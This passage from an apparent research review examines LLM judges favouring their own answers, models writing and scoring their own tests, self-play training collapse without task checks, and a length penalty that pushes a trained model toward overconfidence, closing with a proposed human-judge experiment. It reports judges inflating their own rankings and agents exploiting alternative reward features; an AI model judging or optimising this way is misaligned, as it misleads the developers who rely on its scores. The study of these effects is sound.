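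On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Sol's answers between fourth and fifth on average, while Sol ranked them between first and second. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly. Hiding names therefore offers little protection, presumably because models respond to a familiar style.

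How much a judge appeared to favor its own answers depended heavily on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give every answer a low score, including its own, and still rank its own near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but this doesn't by itself show extreme bias, because the other judges also tended to rank Opus first.

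*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt many earlier findings of self-preference. Researchers often measure self-preference by how often a model prefers its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge answers to it, and may choose almost at random. The team replaced the judge's own bad answer with another model's equally bad one and had the judge choose again. Across nine datasets, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

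The remaining preference varied between models. On one set of general requests, Qwen 2.5 7B had seemed to favour its own inferior answers 37.6 percent of the time, but this was only 4.9 points more than it favoured other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5 percent and 22.9 points.

Uncertainty could also explain part of what Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranks partly at random moves weak answers towards the middle of the list, and the two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers. Random ranking can't explain the result for Opus, because it would have moved Opus's strong answers down. The other judges put those answers second on average, and Opus nearly always put them first. The study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not which judges were closer to a doctor's view, because the doctors' review of the answers was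 still incomplete.

### Models that write and score the tasks

When one model both writes a test and scores it, each role can add its own bias. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. In one version, a separate scoring program judged the translations. In the other, the model that had written the texts judged them too. The table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model came on its own test than on its rivals' tests:

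| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Every model ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and scored the translations. GPT kept most of its advantage when an outside program did the scoring, so replacing the judge would have removed little of it. Claude's advantage came mainly from doing its own scoring. Xu and colleagues suggest that each model falls back on repetitive phrases in a language it knows poorly, and then translates its own phrases more easily. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias from writing them for all three models. That bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English.

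*Silencer* (2025) likewise found that the bias of models that write test questions has several causes. Some of the models it tested did worse on model-written tests, so the direction of the bias isn't always the same.

Similar problems can ruin training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one model write short programs and predict their output. Some runs rewarded correct predictions, while others rewarded only agreement among the model's 16 attempts. The team also varied whether an outside program checked each task before it entered training. A task passed if its code ran and gave the same output twice.

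With this check, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when the model was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward, including the correct one. The model had filled its training with programs whose output was ambiguous, so it learned nothing from the right answers. In a simpler programming language that couldn't produce ambiguous output, accuracy no longer collapsed under the correct reward. Checking the tasks can evidently matter as much as having an honest judge, at least where a program can do the checking, but few tasks in human feedback can be tested so clearly.

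### Corrections that move the bias

A developer who has measured a bias may want to subtract it from the reward, but the agent can then exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for length. The responses became shorter but also overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

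This can happen because the reward model has learned to reward several features that tend to occur together. If long answers lose their advantage, a confident tone may become the easiest way to raise the reward. Tests on a fixed set of old responses can miss this shift because they don't include the overconfident responses that training later produces. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

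They recommend letting a policy optimise the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers together, as well as their accuracy. The same check would be sensible after a developer moves judging from the task setters to outsiders. If outsiders are less pleased by agreement but more impressed by a confident tone, an agent trained on their verdicts could become less sycophantic but more misleading.

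### The missing training experiment

A crossed design can show that setters and outsiders give different verdicts, but not whether the difference produces a better or worse agent. Finding that out would require training matched agents separately on the two kinds of verdict. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment with human judges.

The closest comparison uses models instead of people. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to set its own problems and rewarded it for setting ones it found difficult. They compared it with a group of four teachers and four students, all built on the same model, in which teachers earned rewards when a student struggled. The single model ended up setting problems it could nearly always solve. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, it scored 17.3 percent, while the group averaged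 27.0. In mathematics, which neither had practised, the single model averaged 34.1 and the group 38.2.

This supports the worry that setters who rely on their own ability will choose tasks that are too easy. A program checked every answer, so the comparison doesn't test human judgment. It also changed more than the roles. Each member of the group received as much computation as the single model, so the group had far more in total. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also regularly replaced the group's weakest members with combinations of the strongest.

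An experiment with people could run as follows:

1. Four hundred people each write 50 tasks from their own work or daily life, with a note of what they want. The researchers tell half of them that they will judge the answers, and the other half that somebody else will.
2. One model writes two responses to each of the 20,000 tasks, and the researchers save them.
3. In the same week, three people judge each pair under the same instructions: the setter, a randomly chosen outsider, and another outsider who has the note. Setters who didn't expect to judge now do so as well.
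4. The researchers train a separate reward model and agent on each kind of verdict within each half. The six agents share a starting model, settings and practice prompts, and the researchers repeat the training several times to see how much results vary by chance.
5. New people, who wrote none of the training tasks, bring tasks of their own. They judge the agents' answers, and so do outsiders and specialists who can check the facts.

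Within each half, the three agents learn from the same tasks and responses, so any consistent difference between them comes from the verdicts. Comparing the halves shows whether people set different tasks when they expect to judge the answers.

The test needs all three kinds of judge. If only the new setters scored the agents, an agent that had learned to flatter setters would have an unfair advantage. If the setter-trained agent pleases the new setters more and makes no more factual errors than the others, the setters' private knowledge was probably useful. If it pleases them more but also accepts more false premises, they prefer it partly because it shares their mistakes. If outsiders with a note produce an equally good agent, developers can get most of the benefit by asking setters to explain what they want.

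The effect might be hard to detect. If setters and outsiders agreed on 75 percent of the pairs, only 2,500 of the 10,000 verdicts in each half would differ between the first two agents. One group might also judge more consistently and so produce a better agent without knowing anything extra. To measure this, the researchers could have everyone judge a tenth of their pairs again a few weeks later, along with some saved answers to check whether their standards have changed.
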